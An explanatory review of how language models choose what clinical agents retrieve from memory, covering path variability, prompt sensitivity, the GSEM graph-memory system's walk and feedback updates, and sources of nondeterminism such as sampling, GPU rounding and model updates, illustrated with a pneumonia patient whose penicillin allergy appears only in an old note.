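# Language models choosing what clinical agents retrieve: varying paths, sensitivity to wording, and the case for stronger constraints

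## What does it mean for a language model to choose what a clinical agent retrieves?

A clinical agent is a computer program in which a large language model works through a medical task in several steps, calling other software or fetching information along the way. The language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. The program is an agent because it runs the model in a loop. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) divides that loop into planning, action, reflection and memory. In the paper's example, an agent asked to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment) would look up the guideline, estimate the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and propose a monitoring schedule. A clinician would have to approve the recommendation.

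Most of these programs are still research systems. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that the evidence came mainly from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small panels of experts.

*Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (Zhi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model on its own as stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one patient encounter to the next. It also lacks information about guidelines published after its training ended. The prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, has a maximum length called the context window. Designers therefore give the agent a memory store, a collection outside the model from which the program copies a few items into the prompt. Choosing those items is called retrieval, and the model doesn't receive the items left out.

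### What the stores hold

A memory store can hold the patient's own record (notes, test results and prescriptions), medical knowledge such as guidelines and drug references, or lessons from earlier cases. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the last two. Knowledge memory is reference material that changes slowly, while experience memory records what the agent did and how that turned out. *GSEM* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a clinical memory system, stores each experience as a clinical condition paired with a piece of advice, which is marked as something to do or to avoid.

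Real systems mix these, and their labels vary. *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evolving picture of the patient in a "working memory" and puts both guidelines and past cases into an "experience memory". *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) treats retrieving past experience and searching outside knowledge as separate settings, and calls only the second "agentic RAG". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the general term for answering from fetched text. The contents matter more to the patient than the label. If a search misses a guideline passage, the model may still have learned the gist in training, but training can't replace a missing note about this patient's allergy.

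### One patient, three ways of searching

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts retrieval systems by whether a designer sets the order of steps in advance or the model chooses it while the program runs.

A 71-year-old woman comes into hospital with fever and a cough, and her chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Nine years ago, a nurse at another clinic wrote that her face had swollen after a dose of penicillin. Nobody copied this into the hospital's allergy list, so the old note is the only mention of the reaction. A clinical agent can search her record, a set of guidelines and a file of lessons from earlier cases. The admitting doctor asks it which antibiotic to start.

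The simplest method is similarity search. A program cuts the store into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The model also turns the question into a vector, and the program returns the k passages whose vectors are closest to it in angle. An older variant, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, ran both on hospital notes from Stanford, with passages of 4,000 characters and k set to 50. For the woman with pneumonia, such a search would bring back X-ray reports, an earlier chest infection and the pneumonia guideline. Suppose the old note is mostly about a dental abscess and ranks sixtieth. With k set to 50, the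 search will leave it out every time, as long as the store, the question and the embedding model stay the same.

Graph search needs a memory graph, a store whose items are linked. In *PersonalAI*, Menschikov, Evseev and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of walking such a graph on non-medical questions. Their A* search looks for the shortest path between two items in the question, using an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which way to try first, and collects the facts along that path. Their beam search starts from one item and extends several paths, preferring those most relevant to the question, up to a maximum depth and number of paths. A breadth-first version searches outwards from every starting item at once and favours the facts where these searches meet. For the pneumonia patient, a walk could go from pneumonia to the antibiotics that doctors use for it, then to penicillin,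 and then to the swollen face. Whether it gets that far depends on the links, the scoring rule and the depth limit. In *PersonalAI*, a language model built the graph by extracting facts from text, but ordinary code does the walking.

In retrieval guided by a large language model (LLM), the model reads what it has retrieved so far and decides what to fetch next. The agent that Cahoon and colleagues built first writes a plan listing the note types, time windows and search terms to try. It can then filter notes by keyword, type and date. Each hit shows only the note's type, date and first 100 characters, and the model uses this preview to decide which notes to open in full. It may stop and answer after any turn.

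This agent can handle the pneumonia case differently on different runs. On one run, the model first searches for "allergy" and "reaction", opens the note from nine years ago, and then looks for guidance on treating pneumonia in patients who cannot take penicillin. On another, it searches for "pneumonia", finds that the patient recovered from a chest infection four years ago, reads how her doctors treated it, and stops. Either transcript might seem sensible to a reader, but only the first contains the fact that should rule out penicillin.

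| Decision | Similarity search | Graph search | LLM-guided retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to search for | The question as it stands | Items that match names in the question | The model writes the query and can rewrite it |
| Where to go next | Nowhere: there is one pass | A scoring rule picks the link | The model picks |
| How much to bring back | The designer fixes k | The designer fixes limits on paths and depth | The model decides, under a cap on steps |
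| When to stop | After the one pass | When the walk meets its goal or limit | The model decides, under the same cap |

It is not always clear whether a model is choosing what to retrieve. Many systems called "agentic" prompt a model to follow a fixed procedure, such as reasoning, searching and reasoning again. *A-RAG* (2026) calls these workflow systems, because the model cannot change the strategy to suit the task. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that a program can search ten times in a loop without letting the model choose any part of the path. Varying paths become a pressing concern when the model can change its path in response to what it has just read.

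### Why designers hand over the choice

One reason is that the most useful item may look nothing like the question. A doctor might describe symptoms when the most helpful textbook page is about a disease nobody has suggested yet. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls a search like this "reasoning-intensive" because inference, rather than shared wording, connects the question to the evidence.

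*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty by testing 15 retrieval systems on 876 medical queries. Each system was scored with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The best embedding model scored 63.2 on a standard set of general retrieval tasks but 31.4 on the medical queries. BM25 scored only 2.6 when the query was an exam question about a diagnosis. When a reasoning model (OpenAI's o3-mini) first worked through the case and its reasoning guided the search, the best score rose to 41.4. Inference therefore helps, but the result is still poor, at least with these 2025 models. The experiment also did not test LLM-guided retrieval in the full sense, because a model's reasoning can improve a query without the model controlling the whole search.

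The other reason is the length of the records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) found that an average patient record in its data came to about 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than even large context windows hold. The format, a verbose standard for exchanging health data, inflates that figure. But the Stanford records were plain notes, and the median patient had 400 of them and one patient had 9,319. Cahoon and colleagues also report that records often far exceed the largest windows. They had chosen patients with at least 100 earlier notes, so a typical outpatient's record would be shorter.

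Some method has to select what the agent retrieves, and always retrieving a fixed number of items (k) is awkward because questions differ in how many they need. In the data of Lee and colleagues, 80% of questions needed two items from the record or fewer, while the rest needed about 70 on average. The wording of a question didn't show how many items it needed, because the same question could need very different amounts of data for different patients. A model that reads items as it retrieves them can at least detect that it has not found enough.

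Whether it does notice is less clear, and in the Stanford comparison the agents did no better than simpler retrieval methods. Cahoon and colleagues scored each answer by the share of facts it contained from a clinician-checked reference answer. They ran two Claude models as agents, and neither scored higher than it did with similarity search over embeddings. Both scored lower than when they were given the most recent notes, by 0.08 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also fell more for the agents than for similarity search on questions that combine evidence from several visits, where a flexible search should help.

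This result comes from one agent design whose only search tool was a keyword filter, so it may reflect the tool as much as LLM-guided retrieval itself. The larger of the two models answered after an average of about four turns out of an available 300, so it may have stopped too soon. Still, the result fits Tang and colleagues' view that giving the model more control is not always better, and that a fixed workflow can be cheaper and more reliable for simple queries. The case for LLM-guided retrieval rests on searches whose steps nobody can specify in advance.

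### Where chance and wording come in

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A decision to search for "allergy" is a short string of these tokens that the program treats as a command.

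Temperature controls how random the draw is. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low T exaggerates the differences between scores and a high T reduces them. Suppose each action is a single token, and at some step, at a temperature of 1, the model for the pneumonia patient gives a probability of 55% to searching for allergies, 35% to searching for earlier pneumonia and 10% to stopping. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are roughly 70%, 28% and 2%. At 2, they are roughly 45%, 36% and 19%. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so it would search for allergies every time, at least in principle.

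The chance that a model picks a less likely option at some point grows with each step of a search. If the most likely option has a 70% chance at each of four steps, the model picks it every time in only about 24% of runs. Picking a less likely option early also changes what the model reads next, and therefore its later options. A retrieval path is the ordered sequence of decisions in one run, together with the items they collect. Path variability means differences between the paths of repeated runs on identical input.

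Rewording a question can also change the model's choice, by changing the scores themselves. If the doctor types "71F, CAP, abx?" instead of a full sentence, the model computes different scores, and the highest-scoring option may change. A change in behaviour caused by rewording alone, with the clinical meaning held constant, is called prompt sensitivity, and setting the temperature to zero does not prevent it.

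Measurement science has two terms that distinguish these problems. Repeatability is agreement between outputs under identical conditions, including the same patient, wording and settings. Reproducibility is agreement under conditions that differ in some stated way, such as another user or another phrasing. An agent at temperature zero could in principle be perfectly repeatable and still retrieve different evidence for two doctors asking about the same patient. Neither property guarantees a correct result. The similarity search that ranked the allergy note sixtieth, for example, would rank it there on every run.

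In GSEM, a language model moves step by step through a graph of past clinical experiences to choose what to retrieve. Han and colleagues, who designed the system, write that this search "can be sensitive to prompting and introduce nondeterminism in path selection". They did not measure how often either problem occurs, or whether the advice changes when the path does. They do not intend the system for direct clinical use. For safety-critical settings, they suggest stronger constraints and more stable retrieval policies, such as one that learns from feedback.

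## How does a model find its way through a memory of past cases?

Han and colleagues published the formulas and most of the settings for GSEM (Graph-based Self-Evolving Memory), so readers can follow a search through its memory one decision at a time. One language model moves through the graph and collects experiences, and the same model or another one then answers with them in its prompt. After each case, the program adjusts the scores in the graph according to whether the answer was right, which is the "self-evolving" part.

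### What an experience contains

Besides its condition and advice, each experience has a label and a quality score, Q, between 0 and 1. The label is "indication" for advice that worked or "contraindication" for a mistake to avoid.

One treatment experience applies to a patient with an interstitial ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo has implanted where the fallopian tube passes through the wall of the womb. The drug methotrexate has failed, and the patient is stable but still in pain and wants to preserve her fertility. The advice is to operate, because continuing pain after failed treatment points to a high risk of rupture. This experience has a Q of 0.59.

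A language model writes the experiences. It attempts each training case five times, with some randomness, and summarises the successful attempts as indications. For each failed attempt, the program finds the most similar successful one, and the model looks for the first irreversible mistake in the failed attempt, which becomes a contraindication. Because the attempts vary, building the memory twice from the same training cases would give somewhat different results.

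The starting value of Q comes from a set of trials. The program gives the model the experience on held-out cases and records the share of correct answers, a. It then sets Q to 1/(1 + exp(−(a − μ))), where μ is a pass mark of roughly one half. With five trials, μ is 0.6, so an experience with five correct answers would start at 0.60 and one with none would start at 0.35. All experiences therefore start fairly close together, and each additional correct answer raises the starting Q by only about 0.05.

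### How the graph links experiences

The graph has two layers. To build the lower one, a language model reduces each experience to a few short medical terms and labels each term as a condition, constraint, action, rationale or outcome. The upper layer links whole experiences to each other.

Each link has a weight W between 0 and 1, which starts as the average of four similarity scores. The first measures how much the two experiences' terms overlap, with rare terms counting for more. The second compares only the roles of the steps in their chains of reasoning, so two experiences can match if both go from a condition to an action to an outcome. The third is a language model's rating of how similar the pair is. The fourth is 1 if both experiences belong to the same type of task, such as treatment, and 0 otherwise. The program creates a link when the average exceeds 0.35.

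This threshold is easy to meet. Two treatment experiences get 0.25 from their task type alone. If the model also rates them 0.5, which its instructions define as moderately related, the average is 0.375 and the program links them, even if they share no terms.

Han and colleagues describe the model's rating as a measure of joint-use value, meaning whether two experiences are worth retrieving together. But the prompt in their paper has the model rate mainly how similar the two are in clinical context, strategy and reasoning, which doesn't always match how well they complement each other. A warning about drug allergy can be essential alongside an experience about pneumonia without resembling it much, so weights based on similarity could give the warning a weak link or none.

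### One step of the walk

A search begins with code that looks for experiences that share medical terms with the new case and experiences whose embeddings are close to its own. The code merges the two lists and ranks the result by a mix of embedding similarity and BM25 score. The top few experiences become the seeds, and the walk starts from all of them at once.

At each step, code lists the neighbours of the current experience that the search has not yet visited, scores each one as (W + Q)/2, and keeps the best five. The model receives only the identifier and the condition of these five. It doesn't receive their advice, their labels or their scores. It then chooses one of four actions:

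- COLLECT keeps the current experience for the final answer.
- EXPLORE moves to one of the five candidates.
- BACKTRACK moves to a candidate from an earlier step.
- STOP ends the search.

Code ranks the seeds and picks the shortlist of five by fixed arithmetic, and it ends the search after 60 steps if the model has not already stopped. The model chooses where to go from the shortlist, what to keep, when to turn back and when to stop.

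Suppose the case description for the woman with pneumonia mentions that she had an unexplained reaction to an antibiotic years ago. The search has reached an experience about pneumonia in older patients, which has six unvisited neighbours. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Condition of the neighbouring experience | W | Q | Score | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, recovered from an earlier episode | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.615 | Yes |
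| Pneumonia, past reaction to an antibiotic | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.610 | Yes |
| Pneumonia with confusion and low blood pressure | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | Yes |
| Pneumonia with reduced kidney function | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.530 | Yes |
| Pneumonia with fluid around the lung | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.500 | Yes |
| Pneumonia after choking on food | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.495 | No |

The earlier-recovery and antibiotic-reaction experiences have almost the same score. Choosing the highest score would always lead to the earlier-recovery experience. The model doesn't have these scores, so it compares the conditions with the case. Suppose it gives a probability of 38% to exploring the earlier-recovery experience, 36% to exploring the antibiotic-reaction one, and 26% to everything else. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs would choose the two experiences about equally often. At a temperature of 0, the model would in principle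 always choose the earlier-recovery experience, but a small change in the wording of the case could reverse the two-point difference. Han and colleagues do not report the temperature they used, the number of seeds or the prompt that guides the walk.

The bottom of the list also has a near-tie. The experience about choking misses the list by 0.005, so the model cannot move to it from here, however well that experience fits the patient. This happens on every run as long as the graph stays the same.

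Showing only the conditions keeps the prompt short, but the model then picks a direction before it has read any advice. Two experiences can have nearly the same condition and opposite labels, one recommending a drug and the other warning against it. They would look alike on the shortlist, and nothing in the published design makes the model collect both.

Even if the most probable action had a 95% chance at each step, the model would take it at all 60 steps of a walk in only about 5% of runs. Most walks may be much shorter, and different paths can still end with the same collection. Using several seeds and allowing backtracking should also help, because the model can still reach the rest of the graph after an unlucky step.

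A designer can give the model much less control over the search than this. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes GraphMemory, in which a model reads a compact index and names up to six entry points. Code then follows the two strongest links from each item, goes no further than two links from an entry point, loads at most 12 items, and breaks ties by the items' identifiers. The model makes one selection per search instead of up to 60 decisions, and the same entry points and link weights always produce the same path. However, the code can't change direction based on what an item contains. If the model names no valid entry point, the agent works without any memory.

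### How much the memory helps

Han and colleagues tested GSEM on 329 diagnosis cases and 148 treatment cases from MedR-Bench, a benchmark of patient cases drawn from clinical reports. They built the memory from other cases in the same benchmark, half of them diagnosis and half treatment. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the language models. The scoring was automatic, and the figures below come from a graph that had not yet evolved through feedback.

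The clearest gain was on treatment cases, where DeepSeek got 57.43% right alone and 94.59% with GSEM, a difference of 55 cases. Simpler memories achieved most of that gain. Ordinary retrieval of five experiences by word matching and embeddings reached 84.46%, and A-Mem, which searches by similarity and brings in linked notes, reached 92.57%. GSEM beat A-Mem by three cases out of 148. If the two results were independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference would run from about −4 to +8 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that DeepSeek benefits from a memory of past cases, but little evidence that a model-guided walk is better than a simpler search.

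Results on exam questions are less consistent. DeepSeek's score on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 31% without memory to 27% with GSEM. Han and colleagues suspect that recent models' training data included many such questions, which would leave less for a memory to add.

They also replaced the multiple seeds with a single starting point. GSEM then got eight more diagnosis cases and three more treatment cases wrong, and they conclude that several starting points make the search less sensitive to where it begins. That is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy and not whether repeated walks agree. The same comparison shows larger drops on MedBullets, another set of exam questions, but those figures are unreliable. GSEM's score there is 34.00%, while the main results give it 49.43% on the same set. (The main results do contain a 34.00%, for a different set called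 MedExQA, so this may be a labelling error.)

The most informative experiment for this question replaced the model that traverses the graph but kept the model that answers.

| Model that chooses the path | Model that answers | Diagnosis (%) | Treatment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no memory) | DeepSeek | 87.87 | 57.43 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 94.22 | 94.59 |
| Qwen | DeepSeek | 96.66 | 95.95 |
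| None (no memory) | Qwen | 89.97 | 60.14 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 91.49 | 66.89 |
| DeepSeek | Qwen | 87.84 | 61.49 |

Swapping the model that chooses the path changed accuracy by between 1.4 and 5.4 points. Han and colleagues emphasise that this is small compared with the effect of swapping the answering model, which changed treatment accuracy by about 30 points. They take this as a sign that a cheap model can choose the path, and the smaller model did give the better result in all four comparisons.

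But 1.4 to 5.4 points is not small compared with the differences between memory systems. When Qwen answered and DeepSeek chose the path, diagnosis accuracy was about two points lower than Qwen's accuracy with no memory. When Qwen also chose the path, accuracy was one and a half points higher than with no memory. In this case, whether the memory helped or hurt depended on which model chose the path. The totals may also understate how many answers changed, because cases that went from wrong to right cancel out cases that went from right to wrong.

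It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. Han and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for each configuration, so a real difference in how well DeepSeek and Qwen choose paths can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs of the same model. Their 95% confidence intervals for reasoning quality reflect the limited number of patients, not how much the results would vary if the model searched the graph again. They report no tests of the retriever with repeated runs or reworded cases, and as of December 2026 no later version or follow-up appears to have added them.

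Other groups have run small checks of this kind on non-medical systems. *RLM-on-KG* (2026) reports differences of about two points between repeated runs of a graph-walking model at temperature zero. In *MEME* (2026), the memory system that searched in a model-driven loop varied most over five trials.

### How one search changes the next

The results so far treat the graph as fixed. In use, GSEM changes it after every case, so a choice the model makes for one patient can affect what it retrieves for the next.

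The program receives a feedback score, Δ, between −1 and 1, which Han and colleagues base on whether the answer was correct. It divides Δ among the experiences the search collected, in proportion to 0.8 to the power of each one's rank. With three experiences, the shares are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The program multiplies each share by a learning rate of 0.1 and adds the result to that experience's Q value, so a correct answer (Δ = 1) raises the three values by 0.041, 0.033 and 0.026. The top-ranked experience gains nearly as much as it would from one more success in the initial trials.

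The program also updates the scores of the links between collected experiences. For each link, it multiplies the shares of the two connected experiences, then divides by the sum of these products over all the links in the collection. With one link between each pair and a learning rate of 0.05, the link score W rises by 0.020 between the first and second experiences, 0.016 between the first and third, and 0.013 between the second and third. Every other score in the graph stays the same.

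Two runs of the pneumonia case on the same graph can take different paths. Both start at the general experience about older patients. In one run, the model explores the antibiotic-reaction experience and collects that, the starting experience and the one about confusion. In the other, it explores the earlier-recovery experience instead and from there reaches the one about choking. It collects the starting experience, the earlier-recovery one and the choking one, in that order. Both runs could still end in a correct answer, since the case description mentions a reaction and that alone may lead the model to avoid penicillin.

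After the run that went through the antibiotic reaction, the choking experience still scores 0.495 and stays off the shortlist. After the other run, its Q has risen from 0.49 to 0.516 and its W from 0.50 to 0.516. Its score is now 0.516, so it replaces the experience about fluid around the lung on the shortlist. When the next patient's search reaches this point, the model will choose from a different set of five candidates. Because Q belongs to the experience itself, the choking experience also scores slightly higher from every other neighbour.

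The formula for W could make this effect much stronger. GSEM keeps a running total of the feedback on each link, and the formula as printed adds that whole total to W at every update instead of just the latest change. A link that gains 0.020 from its first success would have gained 0.31 after five such successes, compared with 0.10 if only the latest change were added each time. If the sixth case went wrong, W would still rise by 0.08 because the running total would still be positive. The surrounding text describes the original similarity and the feedback history as separate quantities, so the formula was probably meant to add the total to the original weight once.

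A correct answer also doesn't prove that the collected experiences helped. DeepSeek got about 88% of the diagnosis cases right with no memory. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, an experience that made no difference to these cases would still receive average feedback of about 0.75. On the treatment cases, which DeepSeek got right 57% of the time without memory, the average would still be positive but much lower. So an irrelevant experience that the model happens to collect early can gain a better score, which makes it more likely to appear on later shortlists and gain again.

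If no search retrieves an experience, it keeps its starting score, accurate or not. In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) found that agents in simulated environments retrieved a few stored states very often and most of them rarely. The imbalance was stronger when a language model chose where to go than when the agent moved at random, and the agents made more prediction errors about the states they rarely retrieved. A clinical memory might well behave the same way, with common presentations getting most of the corrections.

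### Evidence that early luck lasts

The best evidence for this kind of build-up comes from agents that browse the web. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory systems three times each under identical conditions and compared them with the same agent without a memory. The spread between runs was wider with a memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with a system called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the overall tendency towards a wider spread is fairly clear.

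Ye and colleagues also traced a case in which the agent sometimes estimated distances with the haversine formula when a map website failed to load. The formula gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere, which was not what the task called for, but it occasionally produced the right answer, and the agent then saved it as a useful strategy. How early this happened was largely a matter of chance, and the earlier the agent saved the formula, the more often it retrieved and used it afterwards. This happened even though they gave the system the true result of each task.

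Unlike GSEM, ReasoningBank uses a conventional retriever, so the extra spread came from what the agents did and what they wrote into memory. GSEM can also add new experiences from recent cases, so it has this source of variation too, and its model-guided walk adds another. But its feedback changes only scores and never rewrites the advice, which may limit the damage from a single bad case.

The order in which cases arrive also matters, and patients do not arrive in order of difficulty. In Ye and colleagues' main comparison, ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. When the tasks were shuffled, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

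Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PATH-Bench* that reordering the same tasks could change which memory agent performed best. One agent they tested, MemRL, closely resembles GSEM in that it uses rewards to adjust its estimates of how useful its memories are. On tool-use tasks, MemRL scored slightly higher on average than the same model without memory. But when the same test task recurred repeatedly among other tasks, MemRL's score on it averaged 3.4 points below its starting level. The drop was 5.3 points when most of the intervening tasks were of a kind likely to interfere.

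Average scores can also hide a few very bad outcomes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested whether agents kept a skill in simulated trading after learning unrelated things. With a method called SkillOpt, agents lost on average 0.53 points more, on the benchmark's own scale, than an agent that learned nothing. In the worst tenth of outcomes the difference was 5.2 points, enough to account for almost all of the average difference.

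Han and colleagues tested GSEM's graph after 50, 150 and 250 feedback updates. Errors on the 329 diagnosis cases fell from 19 to 9, 7 and 10 respectively, and errors on the 148 treatment cases fell from 8 to 4, 6 and 4. They conclude that the benefit is consistent and not a one-off fluctuation. But they present the three results as snapshots of an evolving graph, and they do not report repeating the updates from the same starting graph to see whether the results would be as good.

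Han and colleagues also found that Q values had spread further apart after the updates, which they interpret as useful experiences separating from poor ones. That may be right, but early luck that reinforces itself would also spread the values. Repeating the updates several times from one starting graph, in the same order and then in different orders, would help distinguish these explanations. If the same experiences ranked highest each time, the Q values would probably reflect their quality. Other researchers could try this, since the code and a file of extracted experiences are online.

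## Why do identical cases lead to different retrieval paths, and how often?

If a memory learns from feedback, as GSEM's does, the search for the same patient may change after the system has handled other cases. Two runs can also differ when the memory is fixed. The model may sample different tokens, the server may round its arithmetic differently, the provider may have replaced the model, or the index may return different items. Setting the temperature to zero prevents the random sampling but not the other causes.

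### Random draws and fixed seeds

At any temperature above zero, the program picks tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. For the pneumonia patient, the agent had a 55% probability of searching for allergies, 35% of searching for earlier pneumonia and 10% of stopping. The program can assign numbers from 0 to 0.55 to the allergy search, from 0.55 to 0.90 to the pneumonia search, and from 0.90 to 1 to stopping. If the next number is 0.30, the agent searches for allergies, and if it is 0.70, the agent searches for earlier pneumonia. The same seed produces the same numbers in the same order, so repeated runs make the same choices.

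A fixed seed reproduces a run only if the probabilities also stay the same. If the random number is 0.5499 and a tiny change in the arithmetic moves the boundary between two searches from 0.55 to 0.5498, the seeded run switches to the other search. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add that a change in the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers. A company that runs the model on its own servers may also not guarantee that a seed will work. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, describes seed support in closed services as "best-effort".

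Fixing the seed also hides variation without reducing it. An agent that searches for allergies on 55% of unseeded runs would do so on every run with one seed and on none with another. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, point out that five runs with one seed are a single draw repeated. Those runs give a tester no information about other seeds.

### Rounding on a shared server

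Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should make every run the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

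The cause is rounding. Many models run in a 16-bit number format, BF16, that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because neither small number alone is large enough to move the total to the next value the format can hold.

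A language model computes its scores from sums with thousands of terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, and the way the GPU splits a sum can depend on the size of the batch. The number of other people using the server at that moment can therefore change the last digits of the model's scores for this patient.

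Thinking Machines Lab argues that identical requests can get different outputs because the batch in which they are processed varies, and users can't see or control that batch. Engineers had often blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this plays no part when a model generates text, because the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

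Rounding error usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token leads by more than the error. It can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. These shifts of about three points are larger than the two-point gap between the earlier-recovery and antibiotic-reaction experiences in the GSEM example, so rounding alone could in principle lead the model to choose the other experience.

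They also measured the effect on accuracy, running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With a 32-bit format, these standard deviations fell to zero and about 0.1 points. Some of the variation comes from changing the hardware, so a hospital that keeps the same machines should see less. On the competition problems, the two models that reason at length before answering varied more than the two that don't. Longer answers contain more places where two possible next words are nearly tied and the choice can change, and clinical agents often write out their reasoning before each search.

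Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether models repeat their answers at temperature zero, using three short clinical prompts. One asked for a treatment, one for the most urgent action in a deteriorating patient, and one for a laboratory value from a note. They sent each prompt 20 times to each of two small models, with and without a fixed seed, for 12 combinations in total. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical answers. When one to three unrelated requests ran alongside, answers varied in four of the 12 combinations, with only two or three versions in each. Fixing the seed did not prevent this variation. Answers to the laboratory value prompt never varied.

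The answers about the deteriorating patient all named the same action but gave different kinds of shock (circulatory failure) as the reason. The difference may not matter much in a single answer, but an agent reads its own earlier text before it chooses the next search, so a model that has written down one kind of shock may then search for evidence of it.

Caching can also change the rounding during an agent's search. At each step, the program sends the model the whole transcript so far, and the server usually stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed. If the server has discarded those results to free memory, it must recompute them, perhaps in larger pieces and with different rounding. The same case could then take a different path when the server is busy than when it is quiet, even if every request in the search is identical.

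### The price of identical arithmetic

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference, or running a trained model, as deterministic if the same prompt and random-number settings always give the same scores, down to the last bit, on a given model and installation. Thinking Machines Lab came close to this by rewriting the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

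Within a year, the two widely used open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, had each added a deterministic mode. Qin and colleagues tested both modes with two versions of one central calculation, making four set-ups. They varied the batch, how the server divided long prompts and the reuse of stored results, and compared the scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, no set-up fully passed any category of test. In one vLLM set-up, changing how the server divided the prompt altered the scores in all 90 comparisons.

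A difference in the last bit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the agent's searches would not necessarily differ as often as these failures occur. Still, a setting labeled "deterministic" does not yet guarantee determinism, and whether it works depends on the model.

Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its design preserves the scores, given some assumptions about the underlying software. In a simulated agent workload, Vosti finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of both programs. So far it runs only on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their parts.

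Other groups are trying to reduce the slowdown from deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force a whole batch onto slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. It instead generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed calculation and redoes the parts that differ. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding the batches so that the fast code always receives the same shape of input. Different GPU designs can still give different results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by restricting the model to arithmetic that works identically on all of them.

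A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can use a deterministic mode and test it, or process one request at a time. Processing requests one at a time is slower. On the server Bellibatlu and colleagues used, four requests took 21.9 seconds one after another and 8.3 seconds together. A hospital that uses a company's service has to rely on whatever that company offers.

### New model versions and growing records

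A provider can replace the model behind a service while the hospital's own software stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ClinSeekAgent* that the versions behind commercial services may change over time, and Buskila notes that this can happen without notice. A new version may score every token differently, so it can search differently whatever the temperature or seed. In the GSEM experiment, swapping the model that chose the path changed accuracy by 1.4 to 5.4 points. This is only a rough guide to the effect of an update, because the swap was between two unrelated models and an update to the same model might well change less.

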